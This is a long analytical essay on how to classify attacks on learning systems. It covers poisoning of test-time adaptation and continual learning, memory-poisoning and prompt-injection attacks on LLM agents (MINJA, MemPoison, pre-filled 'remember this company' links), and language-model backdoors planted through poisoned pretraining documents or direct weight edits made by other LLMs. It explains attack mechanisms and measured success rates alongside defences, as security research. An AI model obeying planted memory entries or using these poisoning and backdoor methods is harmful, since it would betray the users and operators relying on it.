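| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
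| 20% | 83–93% | 100% | – |

Another version of the attack is meant to make the classifier mislabel every image in the batch. When 10 per cent of the images were malicious, the error rate of test-time batch normalisation on the ordinary ImageNet-C images rose from 48 to 79 per cent.

As a defence, Wu and colleagues first tried starting from a model trained on deliberately perturbed images. This cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 per cent when the attacker had 8 images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. They also mixed the statistics from training with those of the batch. In the toy example, weighting the training mean at 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.70, and the input of 1.0 gets "yes" again. But the attacker can respond with two inputs of 8.5, which push the threshold to 1.02. Wu and colleagues also found that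 their defences reduced the risk but did not remove it.

A median helps here, as it did in Antidote. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. The median of the eight ordinary inputs is 0.45, and adding two very large inputs raises it to 0.55, however large they are. The classifier still answers "yes" for the input of 1.0, but no longer does for the input of 0.5. When 20 per cent of a CIFAR-10-C batch was malicious, the median cut the attack's success rate against test-time batch normalisation from 84 to 19 per cent. On ImageNet-C, with 10 per cent malicious images, it cut the rate from 98 per cent to less than 1. Without an attack, the median gave a slightly higher error rate on ImageNet-C, 69.6 instead of 66.6 per cent.

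### Attackers who know less

The attacker in the 2023 experiments knows the model's current weights and can read everyone else's images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example and acknowledge that an outsider would struggle to get this information. Cong and colleagues assumed an attacker with much less access, who prepares images on a substitute model trained on similar data and sends them without seeing the answers. Ten such images cut one classifier's accuracy from 76 to 42 per cent. Su and colleagues object that the poisoned images all arrived before the classifier had begun adapting to ordinary images.

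Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model the operator started from, which is often public, and who sends images while other people are using the service. The attacker sees only the answers to these images, and keeps a private copy of the model up to date by training it to give the same answers. The attack's effect depended heavily on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, their strongest attack on TENT raised its error rate on other people's images from 20 to 74 per cent. The same attack raised the error rate of CoTTA, which averages its weights over time, only from 16.5 to 17.5 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed".

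Work from 2025 and 2026 has assumed the weaker attacker and still found serious attacks. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) considers devices that each adapt a model and periodically merge their updates. It calls full access to other users' data unrealistic in this setting, but reports that an attack prepared on a substitute model still worked and was stronger when the devices merged updates more often.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, assume an attacker who knows the starting model but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a patch that someone could stick on a real object, and sends images that make the adapting model give a chosen label to anything carrying the trigger. On CIFAR-10-C, the model gave that label to 79 to 96 per cent of triggered images, depending on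 the trigger and the adaptation method, compared with fewer than 4 per cent without the attack. Images without the trigger got roughly the usual mix of labels, so an operator watching for a sudden excess of one label would probably not notice the attack.

These results conflict less with Su and colleagues' than they seem to. Nguyen and Nguyen count only triggered images, and the attacker's images have to be in the same batch as those. Their main tests also did not include CoTTA. When they tried its weight averaging as a defence, the attack's success rate fell to about 13 per cent, and rose only to about 41 per cent after they made the attack images more robust. The median was a weaker defence than in Park and colleagues' tests. About 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded against it, because images designed to shift the mean also shifted the median enough.

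The attacker's share of the traffic matters as well as the attacker's knowledge. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) varies that share from zero to the whole stream and treats batches that mix ordinary and malicious images as the realistic case.

### Effects that outlast the batch

In the toy example, the damage lasts for only one batch. If the next eight inputs are ordinary, their mean is 0.5 and an input of 1.0 gets "yes". Test-time batch normalisation behaves the same way, because it recalculates its statistics for each batch.

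Suppose the toy classifier instead keeps a running threshold, made up of 80 per cent of the old threshold and 20 per cent of the new batch mean. Starting from 0.5, the attacked batch moves it to

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.66

The input of 1.0 now gets "yes" despite the attack. But an input of 0.6 gets "no", and so do inputs of 0.6 in the next two batches, because the threshold falls only to 0.63 and then 0.60. Averaging weakens the attack but makes it last longer. If an attacker poisons every batch, the effects accumulate, and the threshold passes 1.0 at the fifth batch.

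On CIFAR-10-C, Park and colleagues found that a running average with the same 80 per cent weight cut the targeted attack's success rate from 84 to 18 per cent. They also compared "instant" attacks, which poison one batch after a run of clean ones, with "cumulative" attacks, which poison every batch. For attacks on a single image the difference was small, with 72 per cent of instant attacks and 74 per cent of cumulative ones succeeding against TENT. For attacks on everyone's labels, TENT's error rate was 28 per cent under instant attacks and 36 per cent under cumulative ones. Accumulation can't explain all of that gap, because the error rate for test-time batch normalisation, which keeps nothing between batches, also rose from 31 to 35 per cent.

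Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, designed an attack that depends on accumulation. The attacker needs a set of labelled images but no knowledge of the model, and doesn't alter a single pixel:

1. The attacker submits images of one class and notes which ones the classifier gets wrong.
2. The attacker submits those images again.
3. The classifier treats its own wrong answers as correct, and trains on flipped and recoloured copies of the images with the wrong labels.
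4. The wrong class takes over more of the neighbouring territory, so the classifier gets more images of the victim class wrong, and the attacker resubmits those too.

Over 500 rounds, the average error rate of one recent method, ROID, rose from 29 to 47 per cent on CIFAR-100-C, while CoTTA's hardly changed. Methods that don't train on altered copies were also harder to damage. The attack takes up the stream of incoming images for a long time. But if the classifier stops predicting a class altogether, Hoang and colleagues consider the change irreversible unless the operator restores the original weights.

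Errors can also accumulate without an attacker. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C, TENT misclassified 60 per cent of the images in a long stream of degraded images, compared with 46 per cent for a model that never adapted.

### A model taught one task after another

In continual learning, a model is meant to accumulate changes as it learns a series of tasks, often without keeping the data from earlier ones. It tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones. One common remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

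*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that makes the forgetting worse. Its example victim is a home robot that learns its way around new rooms. The attacker has the model's weights and can alter the data for the next task, but has no data from earlier tasks. To replace that missing data, the attacker first uses the weights to reconstruct images that the model strongly associates with each old class. The attacker then adds noise to the new task's images, chosen so that a model trained on them does as badly as possible on the reconstructed images.

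Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each and poisoned the tenth. A "reckless" attacker only wants the model to forget. A "cautious" one also tries to keep it accurate on the new task, which the victim may be checking. With elastic weight consolidation, the results were:

| Noise added to the tenth task | Average accuracy lost on earlier tasks (points) | Accuracy on the tenth task |
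|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 68% |
| Random, up to 0.1 | 5.1 | 67% |
| Cautious, up to 0.1 | 9.5 | 59% |
| Reckless, up to 0.1 | 12.6 | 51% |
| Random, up to 0.3 | 12.2 | 58% |
| Cautious, up to 0.3 | 24.7 | 42% |
| Reckless, up to 0.3 | 29.1 | 26% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.3 is a big change that a person would probably notice. The rows for 0.1 are better evidence of what the design adds, because random noise of that size caused no extra forgetting.

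An attacker may not need access to the model's weights. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who controlled only the data for one task and used ordinary image corruptions such as blur. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and corrupted one class in the third. Final accuracy fell from 62 to 44 per cent on the earlier tasks and from 64 to 50 per cent on the later ones. When they trained a model on all the tasks together, the same corruption did not harm the other classes, because the model saw clean images of them at the same time. The attacker has to corrupt most of the affected class, which someone who supplies a whole task can do.

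### In deployment, and causative

The continual learning attacks are causative on the influence axis because they alter training data. They are harder to place on the stage axis, as are attacks on a periodically retrained filter, because the robot is already in someone's home when it learns a new room.

An attack on test-time adaptation is harder to assign to a training stage. The spam filter had a weekly training run and the chatbot had an update, but here the attacker's image arrives, the model adapts and the victim gets a wrong label while the system processes one batch. Calling every batch a training stage would make all of deployment training. Cong and colleagues call this kind of attack "test-time poisoning". NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no obvious place for it because it treats poisoning as a training-stage attack.

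By the carry-over test the attack is causative, because the attacker's images change the label on another user's image. Test-time batch normalisation changes no weights, but the test does not depend on whether weights change. Cong and colleagues also describe a method that adapts the weights to a single image, labels that image, and restores the original weights before the next one. A malicious image sent to that system changes the weights but affects only its own label, so the attack is exploratory.

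It is less clear that an effect lasting one batch counts as learning. One could describe the toy classifier as a fixed function that takes ten numbers and returns ten answers. On this description, the attack leaves the function unchanged, and the attacker only chooses part of its input, as a spammer does by adding good words to an advertisement. However, the classifier estimates μ and σ² from data, and people call the same calculation training when it happens before release. Wu and colleagues class test-time adaptation as transductive learning, an established term for methods that use the test inputs themselves to make predictions about them.

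The fixed-function description treats the batch as one input. That is reasonable if one user submitted the whole batch, in which case a malicious image harms only its sender. It is a poor description of a shared service, where each person submits one image and knows nothing about the others. "Causative" is the better label for an attack on a shared batch, even though the system discards what it learned before the next batch arrives.

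### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The influence axis therefore puts a disturbance that ends with the batch in the same class as damage that lasts until somebody repairs the model. The stage axis doesn't separate them either, as both occur during deployment. Yet they call for different responses:

| What the attacker's input changes | How long the effect lasts | How the operator can undo it |
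|---|---|---|
| Statistics recalculated for every batch | One batch | Label the affected images again in a clean batch |
| A running average | Several batches, fading | Wait, or restore saved values |
| Weights updated on every batch | Until later updates happen to reverse it | Restore saved weights |
| Weights trained on a new task | Through later tasks | Restore the weights from before that task, then repeat the later ones |

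The last two repairs require a saved copy and some idea of when the attack began. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task, checking afterwards whether the network changed in an unusual way, and restoring the saved weights if it did. Their check caught 80 per cent of the attacks that corrupted every class in a task, and 60 per cent of those that corrupted half the classes.

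How long an attack lasts depends on the system as well as the attack. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger, wear off as the model learns new tasks, and presents two backdoor designs that persist. If an operator restores the original weights every night, an attack on the weights can last no more than a day, but the reset does not undo changes to memory stored outside the weights.

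A brief effect can still be serious. Cong and colleagues mention self-driving cars and medical diagnosis among the uses of test-time adaptation, and a car that misreads a stop sign may crash before the next batch arrives. It is therefore better to record duration separately from severity, for instance by counting the later batches in which the attack changes at least one answer. For the toy classifier and the eight inputs above, that count is zero when the classifier recalculates the mean each time and two when it keeps a running threshold.

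## An agent that writes to its own long-term memory

The language model inside an AI agent carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the agent saves notes in one session and shows them to the model in a later one. These notes may change the model's answers without changing its weights.

### The store and its two functions

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe an agent's memory as three parts, (S, W, R). S is the persistent store. The write function W turns the current context into an update to S, where the context is everything the model is reading at the time: the user's messages, but also web pages, emails and the output of tools. The retrieval function R takes a query and selects entries from S. If f is the language model with its fixed weights, a session runs like this:

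1. A query q arrives, and R selects the entries R(q, S).
2. The model reads both and answers f(q, R(q, S)).
3. W may add something from the session to S, and the next session starts with the new S.

A memory entry can be a fact about the user, a record of how an earlier task went, or a procedure for doing a task. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most serious target because the agent carries them out, whereas facts only inform its reasoning.

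Agents differ in how R works. Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its persistent memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw, another agent, checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces one planted instruction through Letta, a memory system with a section that is always in the model's context. The agent stored the instruction from an email in session 1, and Letta was still supplying it at the top of the list before session 20.

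### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which text gets into S:

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Any incoming content, under a general rule such as saving whatever seems useful | The model's judgement of what fits the rule |
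| Summarising | The context reaches its size limit, or the session ends | The summary that the model writes |
| Experience into skill | The agent notices that it has done something reusable, such as recovering from an error | The model's judgement of what the procedure was |

Only the first channel copies what someone dictated. In the other three, the model infers what to store, so an attacker has to influence that inference. A false statement may look like the kind of fact the policy says to store. The model may also treat a claim as important because it is repeated in the context, and so keep it in the summary. An attacker can also make a document long enough to fill the context and trigger the summarising.

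The skill channel has another weakness in agents that revise their own skills. Such an agent runs a stored procedure, treats the steps that caused no error as sound, and bases the next version on them. If an attacker got a harmful step into the first version, later steps may come to depend on it. Dash and colleagues describe this process but do not measure it, because their tests end after one follow-up session.

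### How often the writes succeeded

The benchmark has 3,240 cases. In each one, the agent performs an ordinary task, such as reading a file or handling email, and the material it reads contains the attacker's text. The attacker can't edit the memory or send messages as the user. After the task, a second language model checks whether S contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it does, so "success" means only that the agent wrote the instruction to S in some form.

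The agent then gets a related question in a new session. The second measure, the retrieval success rate, is the share of successful writes that show up in the agent's answer or actions.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Retrieval success rate | Both, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% | about 43% |
| Average | 50.46% | 41.05% | about 24% |

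The last column multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results. These averages don't represent either agent well. Hermes saved false statements that looked like ordinary facts 64.50 per cent of the time, compared with 8.33 per cent for OpenClaw. Hermes saves more freely, summarises sooner and loads its memory every time, all of which should also make it more useful on long projects.

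Both agents ran only on GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark put the attacker's text directly in the prompt, labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. Success rates could be quite different with other models or without the label.

Dash and colleagues also tried four defences designed against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of the attacks that contained an explicit command or another recognisable pattern, but only 42.5 per cent of those that did not. Such defences look for commands, and a false account of how to log in to the office network contains none. It reads like the genuine document it imitates, and the harm depends on what the agent later does with it. Retraining one detector, PIGuard, raised its detection rate on attacks without recognisable patterns from 18 to 47 per cent, but slightly lowered its rate on the others.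 Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent is about to store and recording where each entry came from.

### Attacks through ordinary conversation

The attacker in those tests plants text where the agent will read it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that many users share one memory and that the attacker is one of them. Its attack, MINJA, works on agents that store past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and retrieve similar ones as examples.

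The attacker asks the agent about the intended victim's subject and adds a false explanation that leads it to a different target. The agent stores the faulty reasoning it produces in its memory. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, until the memory holds ordinary-looking questions paired with the faulty reasoning. When the victim asks something similar, the agent imitates these examples. In one experiment, a medical agent looked up the wrong patient's records.

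Across three kinds of agent, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's queries produced the intended record, and on average 76.8 per cent of the victims' later queries produced the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57 per cent on one hospital database to 99 per cent on a shopping task. Honest queries from other users can make the attack less effective. In tests with three of the targets on the same hospital database, the attack's success rate fell from 69 to 31 per cent as the number of these queries rose from 25 to 100, though it hardly changed on the shopping task.

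MINJA needs the agent to keep its records more or less intact, but many memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on three such systems and found success rates of only 1 to 26 per cent. The rewriting doesn't explain the whole drop from 76.8 per cent, because MINJA reached only 6 to 45 per cent in the same experiments even when the system stored everything word for word.

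Their own attack succeeded 77 to 95 per cent of the time on the same three systems, usually with a single planted entry among 2,000 ordinary ones. It ties the harmful advice to a made-up name, because a model that rewrites a sentence tends to keep names unchanged, and the entry takes effect when a later query contains that name. The attack still worked at least 90 per cent of the time after 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, during which the systems merged, updated or discarded entries.

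Wang and colleagues also found evidence that W may be a good place for a defence. When a separate system wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from them, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. In Hermes, where the same model also decided what to store, it succeeded 12 per cent of the time. Several other models provided no such protection, and with three of them the attack on Hermes always succeeded.

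A second paper with the same title, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, asks which attacks a check at the moment of writing can catch. Without a defence, ten models gave the attacker's answer in 62.55 per cent of 1,227 cases on average. The researchers then added a check that compares each new record with what the memory already contains:

| What the attacker plants | Corrupted answers, no defence | Corrupted answers, with the check |
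|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 45% | 5% |
| Several records that do harm only in combination | 52% | 23% |
| A record that does harm only in a certain situation | 77% | 28% |

The last two attacks exploit the same weakness that let focused attacks past RONI, the spam filter's defence. The check examines each item by itself, before the situation in which that item will matter. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot. The check still prevented more than half of the corrupted answers in both rows, and combining it with checks at retrieval and a filter for unusual records cut the overall rate to 10.7 per cent.

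### Buttons that asked assistants to remember a company

In February, Microsoft (2026) documented attempts to plant memories in commercial assistants. Websites had added buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different such requests in links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

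This is the explicit-instruction channel, except that the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. Treating web pages and emails as untrusted would not stop it. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can send messages through the user's channel, so their reported success rates don't apply here.

The evidence for the attempts is much better than the evidence for their effects. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. It did not report how many assistants had stored such an entry or how many recommendations had changed because of one. Where an assistant did store one, the entry would affect answers to questions that the user asked weeks later and that the company never saw. Microsoft classifies the links as both prompt injection and memory poisoning,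 using the MITRE ATLAS catalogue.

### Whether the memory belongs to the model

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues wrote that causative attacks "alter the training process through influence over the training data". Whether a poisoned memory fits that description depends on what counts as the model.

On a weights-only reading, the model is f. Its developer trained it before release on data the attacker had no influence over, and the write does not change it. f receives a stored entry as input text, just as it receives the query, so the entry is evaluation data. No learning has taken place, so the attack is exploratory. Dong and colleagues describe memory this way when they contrast a model's training data with memory records, which serve as examples "during inference only".

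The best argument for this reading is that it keeps "training data" from covering every file a program reads. If somebody changes a delivery address in a shop's database, the shop's software will send later parcels to the wrong house, but nobody would say the software had learned anything. The reading also matches a practical division, since the company that trained the model has nothing to retrain and its other customers are in no danger.

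On a whole-system reading, the model is the function that answers the user:

g(q) = f(q, R(q, S))

A write changes S and therefore changes g. W has the same role as the learner H, because it takes data from past sessions and determines the function that will answer later ones. The text that W reads is therefore training data. An attacker who can get W to read their text can influence that data, so the attack is causative.

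A system can learn, in the sense used by Barreno and colleagues, by storing things. In their 2010 paper, they say that H "can be any method of selecting a hypothesis". The 2006 paper treats even a lookup table, which just stores the answer to each training example, as an extreme kind of hypothesis.

SpamBayes provides the best argument for the whole-system reading. Retraining never changes its scoring formula, only the table of word counts that the formula uses to score each message. Weights-only reasoning could therefore treat the formula as the model and the counts as part of its input, which would make a dictionary attack exploratory, but the Berkeley group classed that attack as causative. The counts are everything SpamBayes has learned, while an agent's weights hold almost everything it knows and its memory adds a few notes. A defender of the weights-only reading could point to this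 difference, but it doesn't explain why the notes should be ignored.

Two further cases in the 2010 paper suggest how Barreno and colleagues would have separated causative attacks from exploratory ones. Autograph, a system that detects computer worms, inferred blocking rules from the traffic of machines that seemed infected. Chung and Mok showed that an attacker could imitate an infected machine and send traffic resembling legitimate requests, causing Autograph to block the real ones. Barreno and colleagues call this attack causative, but they classify as exploratory an attack that used forged intrusions to put an innocent machine on a list of blocked addresses. Both systems produced a list of things to block, but Autograph inferred its rules from data, while the other system applied a fixed policy to the apparent sender.

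If that is the relevant difference, an agent that turns its experience into a skill is learning much as Autograph did, and an attack through that channel is causative under the original definition. The same is true, a little less clearly, of summaries and of facts that the model chose to keep. An instruction that the agent copies word for word is closer to the list of blocked addresses. Awkwardly, this means the same false claim could be causative if the agent paraphrased it and exploratory if it did not, even when every later answer was identical. The whole-system reading avoids this problem because it depends only on whether g has changed, but it also counts the altered delivery address as causative.

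### An injection, an edited document and a memory write

Suppose an attacker wants a company's purchasing agent to favour a certain supplier. The attacker could hide an instruction in a web page the agent reads once, edit a document in the database the agent searches, or get the agent to save a note.

| | One-session injection | Edited document | Memory write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts the text where the model reads it | The attacker, through the page | The attacker, by editing the database | The agent, through W |
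| Which later sessions it can affect | None | Any that retrieve the document | Any that retrieve the note |
| Weights-only reading | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Whole-system reading | Exploratory | Causative, if the database is part of the system | Causative |

On the stage axis, all three belong to deployment. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists writing to memory and publishing content that an agent will retrieve as separate capabilities. The separation makes sense because the two attacks face different obstacles. An edited document stays as the attacker wrote it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentPoison, an attack of this type that succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with less than 0.1 per cent of the entries poisoned. A memory write, however, has to survive W. When Wang and colleagues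 simply joined their trigger to the harmful advice, the attack succeeded 48 to 91 per cent of the time in a database that stored text unchanged, but only 0 to 18 per cent in the three systems that rewrote it.

The edited document is also the hardest of the three to describe as training data. It changes g, but the agent had no part in choosing or writing it, so the attacker changed the store directly rather than through a learner.

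An attack can move from the first column to the third. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an injection ordinarily affects a single run, but becomes a long-term problem once the agent writes the injected content to memory. The same text on a web page may have either effect, depending on whether W kept it.

### Learning from context

A language model with fixed weights can often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. MINJA depends on this ability, known as in-context learning. The weights-only reading overlooks it by assuming that a model with fixed weights learns nothing.

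Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a simplified version of the block that language models repeat many times. They proved that running the block with some context gives exactly the same output as running it without the context but with slightly different weights. The central step is short. An attention layer mixes the query with the context to produce a vector, and the next layer multiplies that vector by a weight matrix V. Let a be the vector without the context and a′ the vector with it. Then

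V a′ = (V + ΔV) a, where ΔV = V(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

For example, if V = 5, a = 2 and a′ = 3, using single numbers in place of vectors, the output with the context is 5 × 3 = 15. Without the context, a weight of 7.5 gives the same output, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to more realistic blocks, and checked it on small regression tasks.

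ΔV contains a, which depends on the query, so another query needs a different ΔV, and once the context is gone the weights are unchanged. This is therefore not training in the Berkeley sense. If it were, every prompt would train the model, and no attack on a language model could be exploratory. The result does undermine the idea that only a change of weights can amount to learning, but it gives no reason to treat a one-session injection as a lasting change, because anything that lasts has to be in S.

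The boundary is still partly a matter of degree. A single conversation can go on for weeks, with the agent summarising it each time the context fills up, and a false claim that survives each summary will affect as many answers as a saved note would. An agent may also save a note and never retrieve it. Attacks on adaptive image classifiers varied in the same way, from effects lasting one batch to damage that stayed until somebody repaired it. For any one answer, however, an entry from an earlier session either was or was not in the model's context, and a log can record which.

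### One write and several sessions

Persistence changes the attacker's odds even when the effect on each session is modest. Suppose that a write succeeds with probability 0.9 and that a successful write affects each later session with probability 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of affecting one given session is

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

If five later sessions are independent of each other, the chance of affecting at least one of them is

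0.9 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.83

The attacker acts only once in either case. More sessions would bring the figure closer to 0.9 but never above it, because one time in ten the memory contains nothing to retrieve.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that the entry concerns tax, that 40 per cent of users ask about tax in every session, and that the rest never do. For a user picked at random, the chance is 0.36 after one session and still 0.36 after five. Real use probably falls between this case and full independence. The retrieval success rate that Dash and colleagues measured corresponds to the 0.4, but their follow-up questions always concerned the subject of the planted entry, so the rate over a user's ordinary sessions would probably be lower.

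### What deleting an entry repairs

In the example, if a user finds and deletes the entry after two sessions, the chance of at least one effect falls from 0.83 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.58. Deletion prevents later effects but doesn't undo earlier ones.

Removing the planted records can work very well for those later sessions, and it requires no retraining. Gao and colleagues took cases in which the model had given the attacker's answer, removed the planted records from what it retrieved, and asked the question again. Between 89 and 96 per cent of the answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. The researchers knew which records to remove, but a user normally doesn't. *MemAudit* (2026) presents a way to look for them after something has gone wrong. It tests how the agent's behaviour changes without each memory, combines that with a search for entries that fit oddly with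 the rest, and ranks the suspicious entries. Removing the top-ranked entries substantially reduced MINJA's success.

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That repairs g only if the visible entry was the only place the claim was stored. The agent may have copied it into a summary or a search index, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that such leftovers can bring the contamination back after the memory seems clean. A poisoned entry can also be hard to find by searching. *MemoryDojo* gives an example from a system called Memora, where the search returned only harmless facts, but one of them linked to the poisoned episode and brought it into the context. Hermes loads its memory when a session begins, so a session already under way would keep the old copy after a deletion.

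A single memory entry can contain both a harmful instruction and a useful fact. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 planted entries and seven automatic clean-up procedures, scored so that doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both get zero. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. No procedure short of wiping the memory could remove instructions embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source, because deleting them meant losing the genuine fact too. The proposed remedy is to set such entries aside for a person to review. A similar problem arises when the agent has revised a skill several times around a harmful step, because deleting the original note would leave the revised skill in place.

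Deleting a false note also doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. If the agent has paid an invoice or sent a file, somebody has to find those actions and reverse them where possible. That requires a record of which entries the agent read before each decision and a way to roll back the results. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any rollback mechanism.

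## Attacks that combine both kinds or bypass the training data

Attacks on an agent's memory are hard to classify because people can disagree about what counts as the model. Some other attacks are hard to classify even when they target an ordinary model that learns nothing while in use.

### A backdoor takes two steps

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes the answers to agree with the user. After training, the model still corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but it agrees with the user if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

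The attacker has to plant the examples and later send the trigger. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that no other attacks in the literature require control of both training and testing data. The causative game already allows for this, because its attacker chooses both A_T and A_E. Here A_T puts the trigger and the wrong answers into X, and A_E adds the trigger to later questions.

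Backdoors are less unusual in this respect than Vassilev and colleagues suggest. The attack on Polygraph, the virus detector, also took two steps, one in the training samples and one in the malicious programs sent later. Some backdoors need only the first step. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention an experiment in which about 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words as negative. If a chosen word is the name of a rival's product, ordinary users will trigger the backdoor when they mention the product.

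Sorting attacks strictly by stage would mean listing most backdoors twice, under training because of the planted examples and under deployment because of the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this by listing backdoors as a kind of poisoning in the training stage and recording control of testing data as a separate attacker capability.

### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

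To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its answers, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

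The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers found the same when they fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

They did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites them as having shown that the backdoors do. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Hu and colleagues have since used poisoned pre-training data to plant backdoors in agents, and those backdoors survived later training on clean data.

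Planting the documents is causative by the carry-over test, because anyone who later includes the trigger gets gibberish. Sending the trigger is exploratory, because it affects only the answer to that message. The test has to cover inputs nobody has sent yet, because an operator who compared the model's answers to ordinary questions before and after the poisoning would probably notice nothing.

### Editing the weights

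An attacker who can write to a model's weight file doesn't need training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, changed weights directly to plant backdoors that worked more than 96 per cent of the time. They wrote that attackers had previously been limited to poisoning.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, planted the same backdoor in two ways. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any article ending in the word "flag" as sports. One method was to train the model further on poisoned examples. The other was to give its weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a written description of the backdoor. Astra could inspect and change the weights, but it had no news articles and could not run the model.

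| | Clean model | After poisoned training | After direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered articles labelled as sports | 0.94% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on ordinary articles | 94.79% | 94.02% | 94.50% |
| Ordinary non-sports articles labelled as sports | 0.70% | 1.25% | 0.95% |
| Weights that differ from the clean model | – | 99.84% | 0.02% |

The two altered models behave almost identically on these measures, although one attack changed nearly every weight and the other changed one in about 4,000. In a simpler network that recognizes handwritten digits, Astra needed to change only six weights. Four other language models attempted the same edit to the news model and failed. Wang and colleagues evaluated the edited models they received, so their results don't show how often a new request would succeed.

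An attacker can also use data to plan an edit to a model's parameters without training any model on that data. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the language model DeepSeek Flash run a target language model and study a small set of labelled reviews. Over 18 sessions with three small target models, DeepSeek Flash's backdoors worked on an average of 99.2 per cent of the reviews they were meant to affect. A session cost $1.74 on average.

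The Berkeley definitions have no clear place for these edits. By the 2006 wording of Barreno and colleagues, an edit is neither causative, because it doesn't involve the training data, nor exploratory, because it doesn't discover anything. Their 2010 explanation that an exploratory attacker "does not influence the learned classifier" also rules out edits, although the 2010 definition of "exploratory" seems to include them because they leave training unaffected.

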